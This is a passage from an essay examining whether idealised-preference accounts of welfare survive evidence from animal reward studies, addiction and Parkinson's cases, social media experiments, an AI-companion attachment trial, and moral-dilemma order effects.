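| 4 (never rewarded) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 (rewarded) | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 (new) | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 (new) | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The bird approaches size 6 most eagerly, though it was only ever fed at size 5. Its tendency to approach is weaker at size 6 than at size 5, but its tendency to avoid drops more.

Nobody has fully explained why chicks peck at the painted rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that chicks first see the red spot on a parent's bill from below, which makes it look elongated. Ross-Smith tested this on lesser black-backed gulls and found little support for it. She found some evidence that chicks peck at the rod because it resembles food, since they also chose food items that were red, thin or striped, but she could not rule out that the response is a by-product of their nervous system. She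 also found that experience affects what chicks peck at. Young chicks readily pecked at flat models, while heavier and presumably older chicks pecked less at these and more at realistic models and real heads.

A single object can also trigger two conflicting responses. Tinbergen put a bright red wooden egg in a herring gull's nest. The egg's shape prompted the gull to sit and its colour prompted her to peck, so she repeatedly began to sit, then stopped to attack it. If she sat for long enough, she settled, because she could then feel the egg and its colour no longer affected her. Her final behaviour therefore depended on which response happened to last, which is a simple form of path dependence.

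None of this shows that the giant egg is bad for the gull. Biologists call the response misdirected because its evolutionary function is to hatch chicks, but the gull need not care about that function. Similarly, someone who enjoys sweets, and would still enjoy and approve of them with full information, has coherent preferences even if her ancestors acquired a sweet tooth by eating fruit. Incoherence requires a conflict among the person's own attitudes, so the more telling experiments are those in which the pull of a reward does not match the pleasure it gives.

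### A reward with no object

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes implanted in the septal area and some other parts of the brain would repeatedly press a lever that delivered a brief electric current, even though pressing it brought no food, drink or mate. The rats largely stopped pressing when the experimenters turned off the current.

The rate of pressing measures how hard a rat will work for the next pulse, but it does not show whether the rat enjoyed the last one. Many people still took the result as the discovery of pleasure centres in the brain. To test that interpretation, an experimenter needs a sign of pleasure other than working for more pulses.

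### Separating wanting from liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, call the motivational pull of a reward *wanting* and the pleasure of receiving it *liking*. They review three decades of work on the distinction in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. If they were right, blocking dopamine would reduce that pleasure.

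Researchers can measure wanting fairly easily by how hard an animal will work to get the reward. Berridge measured liking by facial expressions. Human infants, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. An experimenter can run a solution directly into a rat's mouth and record its expression, so even a rat too unmotivated to walk to its food can show whether it likes the taste.

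To lower dopamine, the researchers injected a toxin that destroyed almost all of the relevant nerve fibres. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two key regions never voluntarily ate or drank, but their expressions were normal when sweet liquid entered their mouths. These expressions could still change, which suggests that they still reflected pleasure and were not just fixed reflexes. After the experimenters paired the sweet taste with illness, the rats gaped at it. A drug that made food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their positive expressions towards another sweet taste.

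When the researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food but showed no more signs of enjoying it. Raising dopamine thus increased only wanting, while removing it had abolished wanting and spared liking. Together, these results are much better evidence that wanting and liking are separate processes than either would be alone.

Studies of people support the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give normal pleasantness ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had sampled the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

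That last result shows how much wanting in this technical sense can differ from ordinary wanting. Robinson and Berridge usually put the word in quotation marks, and *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes their warning that it need not involve a conscious goal. A philosopher who held that whatever a person wants is good for her would hardly mean to include a pull she cannot detect and sincerely denies. Carlsmith's broader list of evaluative attitudes is compatible with excluding such a pull.

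According to Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction, repeated, intermittent use of a drug makes a susceptible person's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and this can last for years after the person stops. Wanting therefore grows while liking stays the same or declines. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it "remained high and stable".

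One rival explanation, from George Koob and his colleagues, is that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. If so, the drug does them some good each time by bringing relief, and their effort to get it is partly a response to that good. This would narrow the gap between how strongly drugs attract people and how much they benefit them. Robinson and Berridge reply that people often relapse months after withdrawal ends, and that stopping some drugs, such as cocaine, causes only modest withdrawal. They accept that many people take drugs for relief and that most users never become sensitised; only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted to it.

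Robinson and Berridge proposed the theory in 1993, so their review comes from committed advocates, and the theory's account of human addiction is still in dispute. Even if Koob is right about why most addicted people use drugs, the results on rats' facial expressions would still show that effort can rise without any visible rise in pleasure.

### Rats drawn to a source of shocks

In most of these experiments the rat also liked what it worked for. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, removed that liking. They used light to activate genetically modified cells in the central amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever a rat encountered a particular object. Rats that received this stimulation with sugar went on to pursue sugar and ignore cocaine, and those that received it with cocaine did the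 opposite.

For another group, the object was a rod that gave a painful shock. Rats normally touch such a rod once or twice and then avoid it. The stimulated rats kept returning to hover over it and touch it. Robinson and Berridge add that the rats climbed over a barrier to reach it and sought out cues associated with the shocks.

The shocks seem to have helped create the rats' attraction to the rod. The later study *Wanting what hurts* (2025) found the same attraction in rats that would not work for the light alone, so it is unlikely that the rats merely tolerated the shocks because the light felt good. The proposed explanation is that stimulation combines with the brain's existing response to an intense event, whether pleasant or moderately painful, and makes the accompanying object attractive. Stimulation does not always create attraction, however. When Warlow and colleagues paired it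 with a standard fear-learning task, the rats became more defensive.

This is very clear evidence that wanting can occur without any liking. It is weaker evidence about human addiction, because drug users don't have a researcher activating their amygdala at chosen moments, and Robinson and Berridge suggest only that a few extreme human cases might be similar. A rat also can't tell anyone whether it regrets going back. It may be somewhat like a person who acts against her better judgement, or it may have no judgement about the matter at all.

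The rod is an easy case for an ideal advisor. Touching it hurts and does no good, and the attraction depends on a laser. Knowing this, a person's advisor would presumably want her to stay away and would treat the pull as a nuisance to manage. Pure cases of wanting without liking therefore threaten idealised-preference accounts less than they seem to. Advising someone is harder when she still enjoys the thing she can't resist, as the ten-year study suggests many heavy drinkers do.

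### When animals have something else to choose

*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* points out that experiments on drug-taking usually give an animal a choice between the drug and nothing. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the water. The rats showed the same preference for ordinary sugar, so the result was not peculiar to artificial, calorie-free sweeteners.

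In a follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, the experimenters tested how much more work sweet water had to require before this preference reversed. They kept cocaine at two responses per dose and raised the number of responses required for sweet water in steps, to as much as 16 times the number for cocaine, until the rats switched. The rats' choices therefore depended on the work required, which does not fit the idea that an addicted animal has lost all capacity to choose.

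But *Sugar addiction*, a review of this literature, concludes that rats' motivation for sugar looks weaker than their motivation for cocaine or heroin when researchers measure effort in other ways. A rat may choose the water when both are available but work harder for the drug when it is the only reward available. If so, choice and effort are two more signs of value that disagree, and it is not obvious which better reflects what the rat prefers.

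Sweet water may also be a poor example of a natural reward. Lenoir and colleagues note that most people ate no refined sugar until very recently, so the rats in their study may have been choosing between two superstimuli.

Company is a better comparison. Marco Venniro and colleagues reported in 2018 that rats trained to take methamphetamine or heroin nearly always chose time with another rat over the drug. In their later experiment with cocaine, according to *What does a dollar mean to you?*, every rat chose company every time, unless it came after a long delay or with a punishment. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) extends the finding to relapse in rats that had given themselves cocaine or heroin for ten days. Much depends on the companion, though. *Friend of the Devil* cites experiments in which rats took less cocaine if their cagemates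 had never had any.

These results count against the idea that a drug overrides every other preference once an animal has tried it. They also make it harder to use laboratory evidence against idealised-preference accounts, because a rat alone in a cage with a lever has poor options, and its frantic pressing might be a sensible response to them. Sidgwick's formula refers to every course open to a person. Someone who drinks heavily because she has no friends nearby may have coherent preferences, ranking company first and drink second. Better information would not change her ranking, but more company would help her.

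About 6% of Lenoir's rats did not prefer the sweet water, and a minority of people who try heroin become addicted to it. An average over many animals or people is a poor guide to this susceptible minority, for whom the conflict between the pull of a reward and approval of it is most severe.

### Craving and the value of a later dose

People, unlike rats, can put a price on a reward they will receive later. Gary Badger and colleagues used this ability in an experiment published in 2007. They asked a small group of opioid-dependent people receiving buprenorphine, a substitute for heroin, to choose between an extra dose and various sums of money. They asked sometimes just before the person's regular dose, when craving was strong, and sometimes just after it, when the craving had passed.

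Participants valued the extra dose more highly when they were craving, even when they would not receive it for another five days. Craving could justify a higher valuation of an immediate dose, which may be worth more to someone who needs it now. But how much participants would need the dose in five days did not depend on whether the experimenters asked them before or after that day's dose, so at least one of the two valuations was a poor forecast.

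Idealisation ought to be able to remove this sort of instability. An advisor who knew what the extra dose would do for the person on the day could give it a single, stable value. But the experiment doesn't establish which of the two answers was closer to the truth. Craving may have inflated the higher answer, or people who had just had a dose may have forgotten how unpleasant craving is and undervalued the extra dose.

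Robinson and Berridge report that cues in the surroundings can switch craving on and off. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little desire for a cigarette during a long flight, but begin to crave one as landing approaches. Vividly imagining drug use can also trigger wanting. This is a problem for the idealisation procedures of Sidgwick and Rawls, which both ask a person to imagine what each option would be like. Someone with a sensitised dopamine system who did this faithfully could produce the craving that the procedure was supposed to discount.

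A defender could have the advisor imagine the options vividly and then wait for the craving to subside before forming a view. This is sensible, but it makes vividness and calm separate requirements that can conflict, so a theorist has to say which takes priority. If she chooses calm, she has already decided which of a person's states to trust.

### Patients whose treatment changed what they wanted

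In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back each time.

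She could report, as no rat can, that she disapproved of what she was doing. But her disapproval wavered, as her restraint did. An observer who wanted to follow her considered wishes would have had to choose between her request to take the device away and her demand to have it back. That demand may not have been only craving, since she had the device to treat her pain.

Dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease have changed many more people, though less dramatically. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients taking one type, dopamine agonists, may develop strong new urges, which sometimes become compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or pursuit of sex. In 2005 Leann Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described eleven patients who had become pathological gamblers while taking dopamine agonists. For most, the gambling began within a few months of reaching the usual dose or increasing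 it, and in several cases it stopped when doctors withdrew the drug.

The timing is good evidence that the drug caused the gambling, or at least released it, but it does not show that the gambling was never what these patients really wanted. A drug that lifts depression also changes what people want, and few of us would say that a recovered patient's renewed interest in her friends is not really her own. The gamblers are presumably different because they regret the gambling afterwards and would have refused it in advance, and we cannot learn those facts about their attitudes from the chemistry alone.

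Some patients also take far more of their medication than their doctors prescribe. They want it more than other people with Parkinson's do, but don't necessarily like it more. When researchers gave such patients levodopa, the amount of dopamine released in their brains correlated with how compulsively they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they said they liked it. Berridge found the same pattern in rats.

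Doctors write up cases like that of the woman with the electrode because such cases are unusual, so we can't use them to estimate how often stimulation has these effects. But they do show that a person can be strongly drawn to something, enjoy it, and beg to have it taken away.

### Which state has the authority to decide

In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a harder choice in a Dutch medical journal, faced by a man in his sixties with severe Parkinson's disease. Electrical stimulation deep in his brain greatly improved his movement but made him manic. He behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and no drug or adjustment of the current stopped the mania while preserving the improvement in movement. He could have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital, or do without it and live in a nursing home, severely disabled but clear-headed.

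The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, when they judged him competent to decide. He chose to have it on, and went into psychiatric care under a legal order.

They followed a natural rule of asking the person when he is reasoning best. Harsanyi's requirement about the person's state of mind amounts to the same rule. Under it, we would consult the buprenorphine patients after their dose and the woman with the electrode when she was calm.

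But an advisor needs more than clear reasoning, and the state in which someone reasons best may not be the one in which he best appreciates what is at stake. The buprenorphine patients may show this, if the calm ones were undervaluing relief. Parkinson's disease raises a further doubt, because it lowers dopamine and so weakens motivation. Robinson and Berridge report that unmedicated patients are *less* likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. So a doctor who treats the unmedicated patient as the authentic one, and the medicated one as a distortion, is consulting someone the disease has already changed.

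Sidgwick instead asked what a man would desire *now*, before a course of action changed him. This rule suits someone deciding whether to start a drug that may turn him into a gambler, because he can consider the gambling in advance and reject it, whatever he will think later. It fits the Dutch patient less well. The "now" in which he answered was a state of severe disability that a switch could start or end, and before he fell ill he had probably never considered whether he would rather be manic or immobile.

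Acting only on wishes that a person holds in both states might seem fairer, but this rule works only when the states agree. The patient's two states would have agreed on the decision if he had also chosen stimulation while manic, even if they led him to behave differently afterwards. His doctors could hardly have accepted a manic answer as competent, but an idealised-preference account could give it some weight. The rule fails for the woman with the electrode, whose states disagreed, and it lets any state veto a wish, even a craving that the person would gladly be rid of.

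The Dutch patient's case still gives defenders of idealised preferences some encouragement. He had lived in both conditions, which is more first-hand knowledge than most people bring to any decision, and he could think clearly when he chose. That puts him closer to an ideal advisor than almost anyone else. Although the choice was extreme and none of his earlier choices had prepared him for it, he reached a definite answer.

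## Field evidence on products people use and regret

Many people open an app every day that they say they would be better off without, which is a far more common conflict than having to choose between a brain stimulator and a clear head. Economists have tested such claims by paying people to give up the product or by giving them a way to limit their own use.

### A month without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would each need to deactivate their account for four weeks. About 60% would do it for less than $102. The researchers paid a random selection of these people to deactivate for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and compared them with the rest of that group.

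People who were paid to leave Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. They also reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the Facebook app about 22% less than the comparison group.

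After a month off Facebook, people valued it at up to 13% less than before. They may have learned what life without it was like, or they may have lost the habit. An ideal advisor would already know what a month away is like, so idealisation ought to reproduce any change that came from learning. Losing a habit is a change of taste, and it isn't obvious why the new taste should have more authority than the old one. The drop was modest, and people still wanted a good deal of money to stay away, so the experiment did not uncover a hidden wish to leave.

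### Habits, foresight and self-control

In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that addiction can be entirely coherent. In their theory of *rational addiction*, a person's well-being in a given year depends on how much she uses, c, and on the habit she has built up, S. Next year's habit is

S′ = (1 − δ)S + c,

where δ is the share of the habit that fades in a year. She foresees all this and chooses the plan with the highest total well-being over her life, giving later years less weight. A harmful habit makes her worse off but also increases what she gains by using. Some invented numbers show how this works, if one year of use creates the habit and one year of abstinence ends it:

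| | She uses | She abstains |
|---|---|---|
| No habit | 3 | 0 |
| Habit | −1 | −5 |

Suppose she gives each year 70% of the weight of the year before. A lifetime of use is then worth 3 − (0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 3 − 2.33 = 0.67, so she starts. Once she has the habit, she loses a weighted total of 3.33 by continuing and 5 by quitting, so she never stops. She may complain about the habit every year without having made any mistake. If the weight were 80%, lifetime use would be worth −1 and she would never have started.

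If most regretted use were like this, it would pose no problem for an idealised-preference account, except that a theorist would have to decide whether idealisation should correct the user's impatience. But researchers can test the theory. If it is right, someone who expects a product's price to rise would cut down beforehand to weaken her habit. She would also have no use for a device that blocks her own later choices.

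Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested both. According to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), they followed 1,933 people through a series of three-week periods. Some participants learned at the start of the second period that they would earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use in the third. Others got a phone feature for setting a daily time limit on each app, which they usually could not override immediately.

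The bonus cut use of the apps by about 39% while it lasted, and use stayed lower after it ended, so the apps are habit-forming. But those who knew the bonus was coming did little to prepare for it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people give little thought to habit formation, contrary to Becker and Murphy's assumption. The limits reduced use by about 16%, although nobody paid participants to set them. Someone whose later choices always matched her present plans would have no reason to set a limit that bound her. The Hamilton Project calls this mismatch between plans and choices a self-control problem, meaning that a person plans to use less in future but doesn't follow through.

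Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on trusting people's plans over their later choices, because the model treats use beyond what they planned as the result of temptation. The experiment shows that people's plans and choices differ, but it does not show that the plans deserve more trust.

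In 2004, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offered a reason for siding with the planner. In their theory of addiction, a person is usually in a "cold" state, in which she weighs consequences properly, including the risk of temptation. A cue such as the sight of a bar can put her into a "hot" state, in which she uses the drug regardless of her preferences. Her choices in the hot state are then mistakes, and not evidence of what is good for her. Laboratory experiments that separate wanting from liking make this mechanism believable for drugs. It is less clear that someone who watches another twenty minutes of videos is in a hot state, and the phone experiment did not vary the cues.

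### When everyone would rather leave

A person can also regret using a product without any lapse of self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would draw an offer at random, and a student could take part only if it exceeded the smallest sum she had said she would accept. Exaggerating that sum would not raise her payment and might lose her a deal she wanted. They then asked the same question, supposing they had also asked the other participating students at her university to deactivate for pay. Finally, they asked how much she would value having all the participating students, herself included, deactivate.

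| Average answer from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other students have had the same request | $39 | $37 |
| Payment she would *make* for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

So the average TikTok user would want $55 to give up the app and would pay $24 to be rid of it, along with everybody else. This looks like a contradiction, but the two answers concern different alternatives. Let the value to her of nobody using TikTok be 0. Everyone using it is then worth −24. Leaving alone is $55 worse than that, or −79. If we assume that abstaining costs her nothing once most others have gone, being one of the few remaining users is worth about +39. Her ranking is therefore

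few others use it and she does (+39) ≻ nobody uses it (0) ≻ everybody uses it (−24) ≻ everybody but her uses it (−79).

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the app is better for her whatever the others do, but she is worse off if everyone uses it than if no one does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a *product market trap*. It requires only that non-users suffer when others use the product, for instance because they feel left out. An ideal advisor with full information would tell her to keep the app while her friends have it, and would also want all of them to drop it. Someone who inferred from her daily use that TikTok made her life better would be wrong, but her preferences are consistent and contain no cycle.

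The same pattern appeared with luxury brands, where addiction is an unlikely explanation. In a separate survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who owned a luxury brand said they would rather live in a world without it. The students did not dislike technology in general, since only 5% would have preferred a world without navigation apps.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. In the deactivation study, 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Slightly more than half of the Instagram users placed no negative value on the platform, which the average does not show. The mass deactivation never happened, because the researchers could not recruit two thirds of the students at any university. But students in the Instagram survey had put the chance of it at about 45%, so they had some reason to take the question seriously.

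Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a trap can arise even among fully rational people with perfect self-control, but some of their results suggest that users face both a trap and a self-control problem. When students ranked three possibilities without money at stake, 33% of TikTok users put "only I deactivate" first, above everyone leaving and nobody leaving. Anyone can already do that for free, yet only 8% of TikTok users were willing to deactivate alone without payment. A trap cannot explain this gap, since the other students keep using the app in both questions.

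As Bursztyn and colleagues suggest, the gap may come from differences between the questions, such as the lack of incentives in the ranking. But they also asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they still used it. For Instagram, 76% of the answers mentioned a fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%. So Instagram is probably mostly a trap for the people who resent it, while TikTok is probably a trap for some and a self-control problem for others. Only the self-control problem involves a conflict within one person that idealisation would have to resolve.

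### Food and artificial companions

The pull of food is easier to isolate than that of social media, which also gives people something to do with their friends. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published a trial in which 20 adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, made largely from industrial ingredients, and two on minimally processed food, in random order. Both menus offered the same calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and participants could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed menu, and gained 0.9 kilograms on it and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other.

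The participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so greater enjoyment doesn't explain the extra eating. But this doesn't establish that the ultra-processed food made them want more in the technical sense. They ate it faster, and its solid foods had more calories per gram, so they may have eaten more before they felt full. A small Japanese trial in 2024, with nine overweight men, found a difference in intake of about 800 kilocalories a day and linked it to less chewing.

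The composition of the food also matters. In 2025 Samuel Dicken and colleagues reported a trial in which 55 adults in England ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet at home for eight weeks each. This time both diets followed official advice on healthy eating, and participants lost weight on both, about 2% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. None of these results shows that anyone's values conflict. Hall's participants may not have noticed the extra calories or may not have minded them. An advisor who knew about the calories could tell a person who did mind to choose the other menu, which she would enjoy just as much.

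In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked liking and wanting separately over time. They added an adjustable signal to a language model's internal activity to make it friendlier and more personal, or colder and more formal. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five settings of this signal, and the participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was. Each week, they also reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which was the main measure of wanting.

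In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the friendly versions and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. Sadness at parting grew over the sessions, and it grew faster with the friendly versions. After the month, people who had talked to the friendly versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though their emotional and social health was no better.

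Wanting something more while liking it less need not be a sign of dependence, since attachment in a marriage often deepens as excitement fades. Kirk and colleagues reply that participants also felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, unlike people in a deepening friendship. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, and 14% as liking it more without wanting it more. Individual trends over four weeks are noisy, so some people would fall into each group by chance. The comparison between randomly assigned settings is better evidence. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the model more while liking it less.

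The measure of wanting is a weak point. It was based on the sadness people reported at the end of a conversation, whereas laboratory studies measured wanting by effort, sometimes in people who said they felt no desire. Much of the increase also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. Kirk and colleagues included one behavioural test, in which participants could spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. But on average the friendly versions did not prompt more goodbyes than the cold ones.

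In another result, appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderately friendly setting. The preference for friendliness therefore has an upper limit, unlike the fish's preference for exaggerated shells. This counts against the view that these products are ever-stronger superstimuli.

The trial did not establish whether participants approved of their growing attachment. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen, 2026), a diary and interview study, had mixed views of theirs. These 16 young adults, all in romantic relationships with AI companions, reported better well-being and new social skills, but also said that the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit. Such a small group of committed users can't show how common this is, but their reports do show that someone can value a thing and feel trapped by it without being confused about the facts.

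### Ranking options only when choices agree

When a person chooses one thing while craving and another while calm, an economist who wants to say what is good for her could declare one state mistaken, as Bernheim and Rangel did in 2004. In 2009 they proposed a more cautious rule. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, explains that it applies where choices depend on *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that affect behaviour but have no bearing on welfare. The rule is that

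x is better for her than y if and only if she never chooses y when x is available.

Maya, an invented person, is deciding whether to give up a video app for a month. When calm, she would pay up to $20 to have someone lock her out of it, but when craving it, she would give it up only if paid more than $70.

| Terms for giving up the app | Calm | Craving | Which is better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
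| She pays $30 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeping it |
| No payment | Gives it up | Keeps it | Unranked |
| She receives $40 | Gives it up | Keeps it | Unranked |
| She receives $90 | Gives it up | Gives it up | Giving it up |

The rule gives her a definite answer only at prices outside the range from paying $20 to receiving $70. Whether she would be better off without the app, with no payment either way, falls inside that range. Learning more about her choices cannot produce an answer, because under the rule any choice of one option prevents the other from being ranked above it.

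Fumagalli notes that Bernheim makes an exception for demonstrable mistakes. If Maya keeps the app because she believes she will stop after ten minutes, but her phone records show that she never does, her choice rests on a belief about the option that contradicts information she has. If she would choose differently after correcting that belief, an economist can disregard her first choice. But if she knows she will watch until two in the morning and still wants to, she has made no such mistake, and the options stay unranked.

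An attraction of the rule is that it never produces a cycle, as long as the person always chooses something. Suppose it ranked New York above San Francisco, San Francisco above Los Angeles and Los Angeles above New York. Offered all three, the traveller from Carlsmith's example could not choose any of them, because a higher-ranked city would always be available. But she has to choose one, and if she picks New York when Los Angeles is available, the rule no longer ranks Los Angeles above New York. It keeps the other two rankings and leaves New York and Los Angeles unranked against each other.

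This avoids the cycle without inventing a preference for her, but a single contrary choice, made in any condition that counts, removes a ranking. The rule therefore yields fewer rankings as an economist includes more states and settings. Excluding some of them restores the rankings, but then the economist has again decided which of her states to trust.

### Is there a consistent self beneath the errors?

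Many economists would like to go further than the rule allows, by removing the effects of craving, wording and inattention from people's choices to recover the consistent preferences underneath. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this *preference purification* and argued that it has no basis in psychology. They thought it relied on a picture of a human being as a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, inside a faulty shell that distorts them. Fumagalli quotes their claim that there is "no general reason" to think such inner agents exist.

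They give the example of Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter and otherwise takes fruit. Suppose Joe has perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning. He knows all about the calories and the taste, and he knows that the position of the cake affects him, but he can't work out from this whether to take the cake. If his inclination still varies with the display, he has not made an error of logic or fact, so correcting his errors will not produce a stable preference.

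The example of Joe directly challenges idealised-preference accounts because it gives a reason to doubt that the improved person would be consistent, at least when she finds two options attractive in different ways and the facts favour neither. The denial of an inner agent does not directly challenge these accounts, because they require only the improved person to be consistent.

Fumagalli distinguishes *ideal* preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability, from *informed* preferences, which she can form from accurate information and careful judgement. He thinks the ideal standard is untenable and defends the informed one. He holds that satisfying informed preferences can constitute a person's welfare even if those preferences are incompletely informed and partly inconsistent. He does not need an inner agent, because he places conditions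 on the preferences themselves and makes no claim about the mental process that produced them.

Fumagalli also thinks inconsistency is rarely so widespread that economists can recover nothing about people's preferences. If someone's willingness to pay varies with the setting, an economist can report the lowest and highest plausible values, as with Maya's −$20 and $70. If someone makes a few cyclical choices, an economist can work from the choices that are consistent with each other. He cites experiments in which people who realised their choices were cyclical were willing to revise them.

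That last evidence is encouraging because it suggests that people see consistency as a standard they want to meet. But the traveller could remove the cycle in her preferences in three ways, so the experimenters would also have to show that people reach the same ranking whichever choice they reconsider first.

Another of Fumagalli's arguments seems weaker. He says that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying confused ones. This is fair when the payoff is money that a person would otherwise lose by trading in circles, or a goal she already has. But we can't use it to decide whether Maya is better off with the app, because we would first need to know what counts as a payoff for her, and we were supposed to learn that from her preferences.

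The field experiments support each side on different points. The Facebook study fits Fumagalli's picture fairly well. A month's absence changed the amount people would accept to leave Facebook by at most 13%, so even if we can't say which valuation is right, the range is narrow and Facebook is worth something to them at either end. The preferences of the students in a trap need no purification, because Bursztyn and colleagues could explain the apparent contradiction by describing the alternatives more fully.

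The phone experiment is harder for Fumagalli to accommodate. An economist can infer that a person's preferred use lies between the amount with limits and the amount without, which rules out the possibility that she would be better off watching twice as much. But this range doesn't show whether she would be better off without the minutes that the limits removed, which are the ones she wanted advice about. Some TikTok users ranked leaving the app on their own first but demanded payment to do it, so the two pieces of evidence conflict about whether the app is good for them at all. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would expect this. Fumagalli could reply that such people are a minority, and that he never promised an answer in every case. This seems a reasonable defence of a theory of welfare for economists, who mostly advise on large groups, but it is less help to a person who is unsure whether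 to delete the app.

### Regret, limits and endorsement

Self-set limits give some evidence of how a person like that would resolve the conflict herself. Someone who limits her own viewing prefers, when calm, to watch less, but she also expects to want more later and decides that this later wish should not prevail. That is close to endorsing one desire over another, and she gives up some freedom to do it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) claims that many people spend more time on social media than they would prefer. That claim would be weaker if nobody had used the limits.

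However, the evidence is one-sided. Participants could restrict their future use but could not force themselves to use more, so the experiment could not have detected someone who wanted to protect her evenings of idle videos from overzealous planning.

A limit also doesn't show what a person would want with better information. Allcott and colleagues found that people overlook how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Someone who knew more about both might set a stricter limit, or decide that she would no longer need one after three weeks. People also set limits when they are calm. Like the buprenorphine patients just after their dose, they may then undervalue the relief that the product gives them on a bad day.

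Regret is even harder to interpret, because the same words can express several attitudes. A student who says "I wish I didn't use Instagram" may disapprove of her own weakness, wish her friends would all leave the app, or think she ought to be the kind of person who reads novels. A limit on her use would help with the first but make the second worse, since she would be missing out. The third may be a considered ideal or only a worry about how she looks to others, and she might give it up on reflection.

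The later behaviour of the people who left Facebook may be better evidence than either. They had lived both with and without it, which makes them closer to informed judges than someone setting a limit or complaining about her habits. Once nobody was paying them, they chose to use it less without giving it up. But the month away had also weakened the habit, so their choice reflects a change in them as well as better information. To separate the two, researchers would have to let the habit return in some of them and see whether they still chose to cut down while remembering life with and without Facebook.

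## Experiments on moral dilemmas and the experience machine

People who gave up Facebook for a month could compare life with and without it, but hardly anybody can compare from experience letting five strangers die and killing one. Psychologists therefore study moral dilemmas by describing them and asking people for a verdict. The method is artificial, but it lets a researcher change the wording or order of the questions while keeping the facts of the story the same. If the verdicts then change, new facts can't be the reason.

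### The order of the questions

Many of these experiments use the trolley problem. In the version called Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, the bystander stops the boxcar by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of scenarios like these to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Of the philosophers who read Push first, 73% gave the two acts the same moral rating, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. Among people outside universities, the figures were 68% and 53%. People's opinion of Switch shifts more easily than their opinion of Push, so after condemning the push, many of them judge the switch more harshly to match.

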